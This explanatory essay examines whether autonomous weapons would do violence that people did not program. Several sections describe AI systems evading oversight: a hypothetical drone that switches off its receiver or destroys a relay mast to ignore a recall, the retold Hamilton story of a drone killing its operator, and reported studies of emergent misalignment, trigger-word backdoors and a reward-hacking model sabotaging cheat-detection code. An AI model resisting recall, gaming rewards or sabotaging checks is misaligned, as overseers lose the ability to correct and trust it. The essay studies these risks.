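# Would Autonomous Weapons Be Violent Without Human Programming? The "Robots Don't Kill People" Argument

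## What the argument claims

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments, campaigners and engineers have argued since the early 2010s over whether to ban such weapons, and some engineers have replied that the campaigners mistake a tool for a killer. On this view, robots don't kill people; the people who design, launch and command them do. They argue that a machine has no malice and does violence only if someone programs it to, so all the blame belongs to humans.

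The wording copies a slogan from the American gun control debate, "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Barry Popik's page on the history of the phrase, *Guns don't kill people—people kill people*, cites a May 1959 newspaper article in which Fred A. Roff Jr., then president of the Colt firearms company, used almost exactly these words. Roff may have coined the saying or only spread it. Members of the National Rifle Association are fond of it, though the association never made it an official slogan. Henigan (2016), in *Here's Why the NRA's Favorite Gun Slogan is Complete Baloney*, explains that the slogan persuades because the first half sounds false at first, but the undeniable second half then seems to make it true.

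The ethicist David DeCosse, in *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan*, objects that no one ever said the gun does the killing by itself. That objection does not apply to robots, because many people do say that an autonomous weapon does the killing itself, or at least chooses the target. The robot version of the slogan is therefore a reply to a view people actually hold.

Collin Boots, then a master's student in robotics, stated the argument plainly in *Robots don't kill people*, a 2014 column for the University of Pennsylvania's student newspaper. He was tired of headlines about when drones would stop killing innocent people in Yemen. Such headlines, he wrote, "confuse the weapon with the soldier", and a similar headline about guns killing civilians would look absurd. He argued that drones are non-sentient tools and cannot be culpable, and that writing as if they could be distracts readers from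 the operators, whose conduct raises the real moral and legal questions.

After discussing those piloted drones, Boots turned to machines that might "decide" to kill and responded to several worries about them. He thought robots were arguably easier to control than soldiers, because robots act on rigid standards and soldiers can disobey. He answered the complaint that robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians by pointing to land mines, which he called very simple killer robots, and to cruise missiles, which find their own way to a target and destroy it after a commander gives them the mission. Armies already use weapons that do not discriminate at all, he argued, so a robot that could hold its fire would be an improvement. He sympathised with the fear that robots would make war easier to start, but said people had feared the same of the musket.

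When a pilot picks the victim and fires, it is hard to dispute that the pilot, or whoever gave the order, is to blame. Boots gives no separate argument that blame works the same way when nobody picked the victim. It would be unfair to expect a full treatment in a short opinion piece, but this step is important to the argument.

### Three claims in one slogan

People who use the slogan usually assert three things at once, and it helps to give each a name.

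- **The malice claim:** machines have no malice, where malice means wanting another to suffer or die, as in hatred, revenge or cruelty.
- **The programming claim:** machines do no violence unless people program them to.
- **The blame claim:** blame for what a machine does falls on people, and only on people.

The blame claim is supposed to follow from the other two. It doesn't, or not without further premises, because the three can come apart.

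A warehouse robot trained to clear the aisles quickly might end up shoving workers out of its way. The robot hates no one, so the malice claim is true of it. Nobody wrote an instruction to shove, so the programming claim, taken at face value, is false. The blame claim may still be true, because a manager who saw the robot hurt a worker and ran it again the next day is an obvious person to blame.

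Suppose a missile battery fires only as its software directs. Forty contractors wrote the software, all working carefully, but a fatal error lay in how two sound components interacted. The programming claim is true here, but if none of the contractors could have foreseen the error, it is far from clear that any of them deserves blame. Now suppose engineers set out to build a machine that wants its victims to suffer, and succeed. That would refute the malice claim, but the other two would still be true, since the engineers would have made the machine cruel and would be very much to blame.

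Most published arguments on the slogan's side support the malice claim. A person can accept that claim in full and still worry about the weapons. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns (2013) granted that robots would typically not act from revenge or spite, but he still called for national moratoria on the weapons.

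### What makes a weapon autonomous

Heyns defined autonomous weapons as robotic weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator. Both the United States Department of Defense and the campaign group Human Rights Watch had endorsed this definition. To engage a target is to attack it. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) quotes later official definitions, which still centre on selecting and engaging targets.

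States have spent more than a decade negotiating the exact wording of a definition of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The December 2025 draft from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". Under the draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the target's parameters. The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

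Before the adoption, the chair stated on record how he read the definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers built it for. In his reading, a system is autonomous if people name a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack. He distinguished this from cases where the attackers themselves pick out a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. The definition is still a working one. In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument but, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports, no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

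Boots's cruise missile fits this definition poorly. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, distinguishes autonomous weapons from those that only deliver force against a target a human has chosen in advance. A cruise missile on the mission Boots describes belongs in the second group because, although it steers itself, a commander chose its target. The land mine is the better example, because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it.

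Engineers also distinguish automatic from autonomous machines. In Heyns's account, an automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, while an autonomous system can function in an open, changing one. Its actions may therefore "ultimately be unpredictable", especially in the chaos of battle or when it meets other autonomous systems. This can be consistent with Boots's view that robots are trustworthy because their standards are rigid, since a machine can follow a fixed rule and still have unpredictable effects. A mine always follows the same rule, but its victims are unpredictable because they depend on who passes over it.

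Heyns also warned that calling a robot "autonomous" does not imply that it has anything like free will or moral agency. An autonomous weapon runs without an operator, but this does not mean that it has purposes of its own or that anyone could reason with it.

Military writers describe degrees of operator involvement by the human's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, as with a remotely piloted drone, the weapon does not fire until a person decides it should. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, no one takes part once the weapon is active. Heyns doubted that supervision is always effective, because a robot may choose a response in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor cannot access, which in practice leaves the human out of the loop. Outlook India (2026)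 cautions that these are not agreed legal categories, and that real control depends on the system's design, how a force deploys it and whether an operator can intervene before the attack.

### What counts as programming

The claim about programming depends on the word "program", which has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, to program a machine is to write explicit instructions for it. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area searching for radars, comes close to this because its firing rule is short and explicit. As Sari describes it for the Lieber Institute, people assembled a library of the radar signals that hostile air defences emit and set how close a match must be. The Harpy compares the signals it detects with the library, dives on the radar if a match is confirmed, and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting.

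An image recogniser works differently. Suppose engineers want a drone to spot mobile rocket launchers. They collect thousands of photographs and label each one "launcher" or "not launcher". The recogniser is in effect a very long formula that turns each photograph into a score, using millions of adjustable numbers that start out random. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the scores fit the labels, and the engineers test the recogniser on photographs not used in training.

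Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. If most of the launchers in the photographs stood in snow, the numbers may come to track snow, and nobody would find that out by reading the code. Sari's example of a fielded weapon with a learned component is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. Its recognition mode learns the characteristics of target types before a strike, then compares camera images with them. Sari writes that it classifies targets by proxies for the legally relevant features.

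A written rule can also have results its writers did not foresee, for example when friendly forces have captured a radar of the listed type. But people can read and debate a written rule beforehand, whereas they have to infer a trained recogniser's rule from tests.

In the wide sense, programming includes everything people set: the training pictures and their labels, the objective, the categories of target, the area and the moment of activation. Heyns meant something similar when he wrote that humans would stay in a "wider loop", because they would program the ultimate goals and decide when to switch the weapon on. Sari likewise finds that every autonomous weapon depends on human decisions. People decide which kinds of object are lawful targets, build the target profile and set the confidence a match must reach. But they cannot confirm in advance that the particular object the sensor detects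 is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van, so the weapon does that after launch.

In the wide sense, the programming claim is true whatever happens, because people designed every machine and somebody switched it on. By that standard, a drone that bombs its own headquarters was programmed to do so, and so was the warehouse robot that shoved the workers. No possible event could count against the claim, so a commander cannot use it to predict what a weapon will do. In the narrow sense, the claim does help with prediction, but it looks false of any weapon with a trained recogniser, since nobody wrote the rule that weapon uses to pick out its victims.

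A defender of the slogan can take the sensible middle position that machines do violence only where people have given them a violent task, however the machines carry it out. Evidence can bear on this version, and it is the one worth testing.

### One drone and three kinds of harm

Testing the argument requires sorting harms by what people had told the machine to do. In a hypothetical case, an army unit fits a drone with a small warhead and software that recognises rocket launchers, then sends it over a valley for an hour with orders to destroy any launcher it finds.

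The machine finds a launcher and destroys it, killing the crew. This is ordered harm, meaning harm to the targets, or the kind of target, that people told the machine to attack. No operator chose that launcher, but the case is still consistent with the slogan because people wanted launchers destroyed and sent a machine to do it.

On another flight, the drone strikes a lorry loaded with drainage pipes, which look like launch tubes from above. This is misdirected harm, in which a machine that people told to use force harms someone or something they did not mean to harm. Boots's land mine causes the same kind of harm when a farmer steps on it years after the soldiers have gone. The middle version of the programming claim still holds in these cases because the task was violent from the start, even though nobody ordered harm to these particular victims.

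Suppose the unit then removes the warhead and sends the drone only to photograph the valley. Halfway through the flight, an operator radios it to return. The drone's software, which its makers trained to bring back as many pictures as possible, steers it into the radio mast relaying the recall, killing a technician on the mast. This is unprompted harm, a harmful action by a machine that no one had told to do harm. It differs from an ordinary accident, such as a drone falling on a house because its battery failed, because the software steered the drone into the mast. If such cases occur, the middle version is false. A defender could then maintain the programming claim only by returning to its wide sense, which such cases cannot refute.

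Misdirected harm is therefore weak evidence against the slogan, however shocking the case, while unprompted harm would be strong evidence. Critics who cite a mistaken strike as proof that robots turn violent by themselves are confusing misdirected harm with unprompted harm.

### What it takes to be responsible

The blame claim is also ambiguous, because "responsible" has at least a causal, a moral and a legal meaning. Something is causally responsible for a death if it helped bring the death about. A storm or a drone can do that, so a headline saying that a drone killed fourteen people is correct in this sense, as Boots admitted ("true in the most technical sense"). Someone is morally responsible if they can fairly be blamed, which is possible only for a moral agent, meaning a being that can act on moral reasons. Heyns denied that robots have moral agency. Legal responsibility is whatever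 responsibility the law assigns to a person, a company or a state, and it need not follow moral blame. For example, a court can order a careful manufacturer to pay for a defect that was no one's fault, or acquit someone who deserves moral blame.

Philosophers usually set two requirements for moral blame: the person could have acted otherwise (the control condition), and the person knew, or should have known, what might follow (the knowledge condition). The second condition includes "should have known" so that people cannot escape blame by deliberately staying ignorant.

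The commander who sent the drone after launchers meets both conditions for responsibility for the crew's deaths, although whether the attack was wrong is a separate question. The commander also had control in the lorry case, having been able to keep the drone on the ground, so blame depends on what people knew. If tests had shown that the recogniser confused pipes with launch tubes, the commander should have asked to see them, and the engineers should have spoken up. If the tests were thorough and found no such problem, the case for blame is much weaker. It may be weaker still for the radio mast, since nobody on a photography flight was thinking about casualties, though a maker who had seen the software resist a recall before would not have that excuse.

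Critics of autonomous weapons describe a responsibility gap, where a machine does serious wrong and no one can fairly be blamed for it. Boots's point that drones cannot be culpable does not rule out such a gap. It excludes only the drone from blame, so the blame claim still needs a separate argument that some person always meets both conditions.

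## Whether a machine needs malice to be violent

Soldiers have killed civilians out of hatred, panic and revenge. A weapon that feels none of these ought to kill fewer civilians, which is why the malice claim sounds reassuring. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further, arguing that if robots prove better than soldiers at obeying the laws of war, armies may have a moral duty to use them.

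Arkin argues that a soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching man is a fighter may shoot for fear of being killed if he waits. A robot need not put its own survival first. It can move closer and hold its fire, and if the man is a fighter, the army loses only a machine. Arkin calls this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. Designers can also leave out anger and frustration. He adds a fault of judgement known as scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He notes that it may have contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots need not share this fault, but they can make other mistakes, as a recogniser that has learned to look for snow does.

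All of this describes what designers could build. An army with few robots has a reason to program each one to defend itself. Such a robot might fire at the approaching man as early as the frightened soldier would, even though it would feel no fear. Arkin himself expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports the kind of moratorium Heyns proposed.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin compares his robots favourably with real soldiers, relying on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Some 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents.

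*Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reverses the survey's figures to point out that roughly 90 per cent reported no such mistreatment, in one of the deadliest operations for American ground troops in decades. It wrongly gives 53 per cent as the share who agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, when only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed. The reversal is otherwise fair, but a tenth of an army is still many people. The bigger problem is that the survey covers only humans. It links anger with abuse among soldiers, and Arkin has no comparable figure for robots.

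Heyns granted that robots would typically not act from revenge or spite, and wrote that "unless specifically programmed to do so" they would not intentionally make civilians suffer, for example through torture. This version of the programming claim allows that a robot could be programmed to cause such suffering. Heyns also saw a drawback in removing emotion, because that removes compassion too. Human soldiers are capable of depravity but sometimes show mercy that no rule requires, whereas a robot built to meet the legal minimum could never exceed it.

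### "Robots don't rape"

Heyns added that robots do not rape, and supporters of the weapons have emphasized this claim. The political scientist Charli Carpenter heard it several times at the treaty experts' meeting in Geneva in May 2014 and replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. She pointed out that the definition of rape in international criminal law covers penetration with any object, so it requires neither a male body nor lust, and someone could build a machine to do it.

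Carpenter's main objection was that the delegates imagined rape as a crime of undisciplined men, when states have often ordered it. Japan forced Korean women into sexual slavery during the Second World War as a matter of policy. In Bosnia, commanders ordered soldiers to rape and threatened them with castration and death if they refused. Carpenter also cited data that Dara Cohen, a political scientist at Harvard, had collected on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. Rape by state forces was reported in 67 of them, and rape in detention was reported in 85 per cent of those 67.

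Cohen's counts show that state forces commit rape, but not that states order it. Rape in detention is stronger evidence of orders, since the state runs the prison. The historical cases are the best evidence, and they are enough for Carpenter, who needs only the premise that some governments with robots would give such orders. She objects that supporters of autonomous weapons compare the robot with an average soldier whose state wants soldiers to follow the law, and so leave out the crimes soldiers commit because they obey the state.

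The following year, two researchers in Oslo, Sandvik and Lohne (2015), took up the point in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They recall debating a law professor who insisted that a war fought with autonomous weapons would be a war without rape. They suspect that lobbyists and arms makers are using the moral force of the campaign against wartime rape to win customers. They may be right, but that wouldn't make the argument unsound. Their stronger objection, made in *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?* (2015), is that a robot, unlike a human soldier, cannot refuse an illegal command to rape.

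Campaigners for a ban worry about rulers who turn autonomous weapons on their own people. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) grants that robots would not respond to threats in fear or anger, but adds that they would also lack the natural human inhibition against killing. Even hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and a leader with autonomous weapons would not face that risk. The organisation's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concedes that people violate human rights, sometimes egregiously, but notes that people also uphold the rights of others every day.

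How much this matters depends on how often soldiers hold back. Arkin reports a US Army study by S. L. A. Marshall from the Second World War, in which only 15 per cent of 400 men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at the 15 per cent figure. If it is even roughly right, though, soldiers often show a reluctance to fire that Arkin lists among their failings and Human Rights Watch would not want to lose.

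Sandvik and Lohne overstate their case when they say that a robot cannot refuse, since engineers could program one to reject certain orders. Arkin lists the military's possible reluctance to grant robots a right of refusal among the objections he thinks he can answer. Heyns doubted that robots could tell legal orders from illegal ones. Even if they could, a government planning a massacre would not program them to refuse illegal orders. Armin Krishnan, a security scholar writing for E-International Relations, adds that a government facing defeat might remove its robots' ethical safeguards. He thinks robots would carry out genocide without the hesitation that most soldiers would feel.

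These critics accept that robots do what they are programmed to do, and Carpenter expects robots to follow unlawful orders for that reason. The massacres they fear here would be ordered by people, not started by robots on their own, and the blame would fall on whoever gave the order, as Boots would say. But the critics reject the reassurance that people draw from the slogan, that violence will be rarer or milder when the weapon feels no hatred, since the ruler who gives the order may still feel it.

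### Violence as a means

One of Arkin's own sources points towards a different objection, to the programming claim itself. He reproduces a list of reasons people kill civilians in war from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*. The list includes revenge and lust for power, but also "utility", meaning that the killing helps the war effort, and the pre-emptive killing of civilians who might later become fighters. Arkin says all these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so.

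A machine's lack of feeling plausibly rules out revenge, but it does not rule out violence that serves a goal. A person can calmly decide that killing civilians would help win a war. This is instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because it helps to reach a goal, not because it is wanted for itself. A machine that searches for the action that best serves its objective reasons this way by design. Duck of Minerva's 2017 post raises a related possibility, that a system trained on data about past wars might find that rape works as a military tactic and copy it without remorse. The post then says the same machine "will always act as directed", which is hard to reconcile with its learning a crime that nobody directed.

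Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess-playing robot as his example. He argued that unless its designers take special care, a sufficiently advanced robot will resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. It will also try to acquire resources, because more computing power would help it play better. These aims follow from having a goal and being good at pursuing it, so nobody has to program them in.

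In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine need not be kind. He also argued that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, and he expected capable agents to pursue these aims whatever their final goals were. The aims included staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, thinking better, improving their technology and gaining resources.

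Both arguments were informal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a similar result mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible score. "Power" here means the ability to achieve many different goals from a given situation, not necessarily power over people.

In a simple example, a machine can go left to a single ending, in which someone switches it off, or go right, where it stays on and can choose among three other endings. If each of the four endings gets a random score, the highest score will be on the right three times out of four, so staying on is the best policy for three quarters of these random goals. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least half of all goals favour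 the side with more options. They count goals by taking any way of scoring the situations and shuffling the scores among them.

The result rests on several assumptions. The world has a finite number of situations, and the machine can detect which one it is in. It follows the best possible policy for its goal. Staying on leaves it more options than being switched off. For the results about the long run, it must give distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. The shuffling also gives goals that no engineer would choose the same weight as any others. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in many real tasks the machine can observe only part of its situation, and that they had not proved that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

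### Five targets and a recall order

A weapon does not have a random goal, because somebody chose its goal. Its case is therefore simpler than Turner's and needs only arithmetic.

A hypothetical drone's software earns 10 points for each rocket launcher the drone destroys. Five launchers are left, and there is a 40% chance that the operator will call the drone off before it reaches the first. The software compares two plans. It can leave the receiver on and obey any order that comes, or switch the receiver off now and continue the attack.

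If the program obeys, it scores 50 points when no order comes and nothing more when one does. There is a 60% chance that no order comes, so its expected score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. If it ignores the order, it scores 50 for certain. A program that picks the higher expected score will switch off the receiver. It has no anger at the operator and no wish to survive, and nobody wrote an instruction to disobey.

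The designers can fix this by subtracting more than 20 points for switching off the receiver. With a penalty of 15, ignoring the order is still worth 35, so the drone ignores it. A penalty of 25 reduces that to 25, and the drone obeys. If the drone loses points only for disobeying an order that was actually sent, which happens on four flights in ten, the penalty must be above 50 to have the same effect. Even then, the fix covers only the methods the designers thought of. If knocking down the mast that relays the order carries no penalty, that plan is still worth 50.

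Rewarding the drone for obeying is no simpler. If it gets 50 points for turning back when called, it scores the same with or without the order and has no reason to interfere. If it gets 60, it scores higher when called back, so it has a reason to alarm the operator into giving the order. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on designing machines that accept correction, but did not find a complete solution.

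The calculation is the same if the drone earns 10 points per photograph instead of per launcher, with five photographs left to take. Knocking down the mast still gives it a higher score. Doing so would be unprompted harm, which would make even the middle version of the programming claim false.

But the argument works only for a machine that plans, meaning it compares the results of different actions before choosing one. Its model of the world must also include the recall order as something that would lower its score and that it could prevent. Without either of these, the software never calculates the numbers 30 and 50.

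A drone that only matches images does neither. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, describe existing weapons that work much as the Harpy does, matching sensor signals to stored signatures. The weapons' software cannot assess whether civilians are nearby. A recall order to such a drone either triggers the command to turn back or fails to get through. The drone can still hit the wrong thing, as with the lorry full of drainage pipes, but it cannot work out that the operator is in the way.

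A reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow in The Conversation argues more broadly that a robot has "no purpose, only a task" and that robots cannot imagine alternative futures. This describes the matching drone well, but it is false of machines in general, because a chess program compares many possible futures before each move without imagining anything in the human sense.

A planning machine need not treat the order as an obstacle either. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), a mathematical study of a robot that is unsure what its user wants. Suppose the drone's software allows that the five objects ahead may be buses, each worth minus 10 points, and that the operator calls it off exactly when they are. Ignoring the order is now worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 points, while obeying is still worth 30. The drone obeys even without a penalty for disobeying,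 because the order is evidence that attacking would lower its score. This works only if the software is uncertain about the targets and treats the operator as better informed. If it is wrongly certain that they are launchers, the incentive to ignore the order returns.

Carpenter worried about a machine that never refuses an order. The planning drone does refuse one, but not out of conscience. The same machine could carry out an order to shell a village and then ignore the order to stop.

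### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, many people came to believe that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's report, he described a simulated drone that earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final approval. The operator sometimes refused approval, so the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then penalized it for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

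News outlets around the world reported this as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave. It illustrates the incentive in the worked example, including a penalty that applies to one method but not another. But a thought experiment can only show what follows from its assumptions, and one assumption here is odd. The operator was supposed to approve each strike beforehand. If the drone had earned points only for approved strikes, killing the operator would have gained it nothing. The imaginary designers must have made the avoidable human mistake of awarding points for unapproved strikes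 too.

Even if Hamilton's story had been true, it would have damaged the slogan less than the headlines suggested. People had told the drone to destroy things, so the operator's death would count as misdirected harm, although it would be far stranger than a strike on the wrong lorry. The story does not involve a photography drone, which is the harder case.

### Do goals lead to domination?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that intelligence alone would not make machines want to take over. In their view, people want to dominate one another because evolution rewarded it, and machines have no such history.

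Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, replied in an online debate with LeCun that the danger needs no such drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an incentive to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. The drone example shows that the incentive appears without any instinct for survival, as Russell argued, and that a large enough penalty removes it, as LeCun argued. They disagree about whether engineers will foresee every method that needs a penalty.

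The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined an agent with desires picked at random and used decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would tend to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He concluded that the argument at best weakly supports the view that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

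Gallow's result is a serious problem for predictions of disaster that rest only on a machine having goals. It matters less for weapons, because armies do not pick goals at random, and a drone with the goal "destroy as many launchers as possible" can destroy more of them if it stays in the air. The case against the slogan also does not depend on machines seeking domination. The photography drone would kill the technician on the mast even though it has no goal of ruling anyone and would stop after the fifth photograph.

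Krishnan raises a more practical doubt in E-International Relations. He argues that armies are unlikely to want weapons that are inherently unpredictable or clever enough to reject orders, and that for offensive missions they will prefer machines that attack particular targets chosen in advance. Armies do have good reason to avoid a drone that ignores its operator, but they can only avoid problems that testing reveals. They also have a reason to want drones that can work without an operator. Heyns noted that one attraction of autonomous weapons is that they can keep operating behind enemy lines after communications have failed. Because such a drone continues its mission when it loses radio contact, switching off its own receiver would raise its score if its software also plans and scores targets as in the example.

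## Experiments on AI systems that were not told to do harm

The drone that knocks down a radio mast so that it can keep taking pictures is hypothetical. To test whether real software behaves this way, researchers give a system a task that contains no order to do harm, make a harmful action available, and count how often the system takes it. They also need a comparison, such as a second run without the suspected cause of the harm, to tell whether the system tends to do harm or the test is one that almost any system would fail.

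### Apples and dogfights

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). They put two software players on a grid with a patch of apples. Each apple a player picked earned it one point and grew back after a while. The players could also fire a beam at each other. A hit earned no points, but two hits removed the other player from the game for a set time.

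The players started with random moves and improved by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more points. After 40 million steps, players fired more often if they had trained where apples grew back more slowly or where a hit put a rival out for longer.

To see why, suppose hypothetically that the patch yields one apple every 10 steps and two players share the crop equally, so each gets 2.5 apples in 50 steps. A player that removes the other for all 50 steps gets 5. Firing therefore increases a player's harvest as long as aiming and shooting take less time than picking 2.5 apples. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, removing a rival gains nothing because the rival doesn't reduce the player's harvest.

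The apple pickers had only learned which action tended to earn reward in which situation. Unlike the drone in the recall example, they made no plans. A machine can therefore pick up an aggressive habit in training even if it cannot reason about consequences when it acts.

This is the clearest case of unprompted harm among the experiments here, because nobody told the players to attack or rewarded them for it. It is also the mildest, since the victim lost only a chance to score some points. The researchers had, however, put the beam in the game themselves. The same learning method also produced cooperation in a second game, where two wolves chased prey and both scored if they were close together at the capture. They hunted together more when the reward for a joint capture was bigger.

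The AlphaDogfight trials are a weaker case. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had AI programs fly simulated F-16 fighters against one another and a human pilot. The winning program, from Heron Systems, beat the pilot 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks that Air Force rules forbid in training because they risk collision. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the runner-up, which beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by the same score.

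The simulator rewarded only damage. A plane did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose. It did damage twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750, so moving closer increased the reward. Pope and colleagues added rewards to teach the program particular behaviours. Nobody scripted the head-on attacks by Heron's program, but its task was to shoot down the opponent. It used an unexpected method to do the harm it was told to do, which is consistent with the slogan.

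### Violent answers from faulty code

The software in those games could learn aggression only from the game, whereas a language model learns from human writing. A company first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which includes threats, war memoirs and the speeches of fictional villains. It then trains the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 examples of one narrow kind. In each example, a user asked for help with code and an assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. None of the examples was about violence or how machines should treat people.

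The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills, and that a user who had had enough of her husband have him killed.

On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were malicious in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better guide to the model's general behaviour. Another language model graded the answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, though it was much weaker in Qwen. A later version of the original study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, gives rates of up to about 50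 per cent, with the highest in the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues trained several other models to narrow down the cause. One was trained on similar requests answered with sound code, and it gave no malicious answers, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the result. Another was trained on the same faulty code, but the user in each example requested it for a security class. That model gave almost no malicious answers, which ruled out the faulty code alone as the cause. The malicious answers came from training on examples in which the assistant gave faulty code to a user who had not asked for it, without saying it was faulty.

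The researchers also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied with far more of them than the faulty-code model, which still refused most. But the compliant model rarely produced malicious content unprompted, so a reduced tendency to refuse cannot by itself explain the faulty-code model's behavior.

In another version of the experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote faulty code only when the request contained a trigger word. The resulting model answered normally without the trigger word, but with it gave malicious answers more often than the original faulty-code model did. An army that tested such a model without the trigger word would not find this problem.

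In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied why training a model on bad code can lead it to talk of murder. They searched the models' internal activity for recurring patterns and found one that, in ordinary text, was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on bad answers made this pattern more active. Artificially boosting it made a normal model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model made such answers rarer.

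This suggests an explanation. Fine-tuning changes the model's numerical weights until faulty code becomes a likely answer. It could do that by adding many small habits, one for each type of security hole. It could also strengthen a pattern the model already has for how malicious people write, since a malicious person would slip security holes into a stranger's code. The second change is apparently easier to reach through training, and it affects answers on every subject. The security-class examples involve no deceit, so training on them doesn't strengthen the pattern.

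*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. That would explain why old faults return, but it cannot fully explain the effect, because Wang and colleagues found it even in models without safety training. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why the model that Betley's team trained to obey harmful requests lost much of its safety training without becoming malicious.

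Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect without training on code. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in models with only half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred good examples were enough to undo the damage, so it is easy to repair once somebody has noticed it.

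The result closest to ordinary engineering comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. In 12 per cent of trials, for example, it sabotaged code meant to catch cheating models. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared, which fits the finding about the security class.

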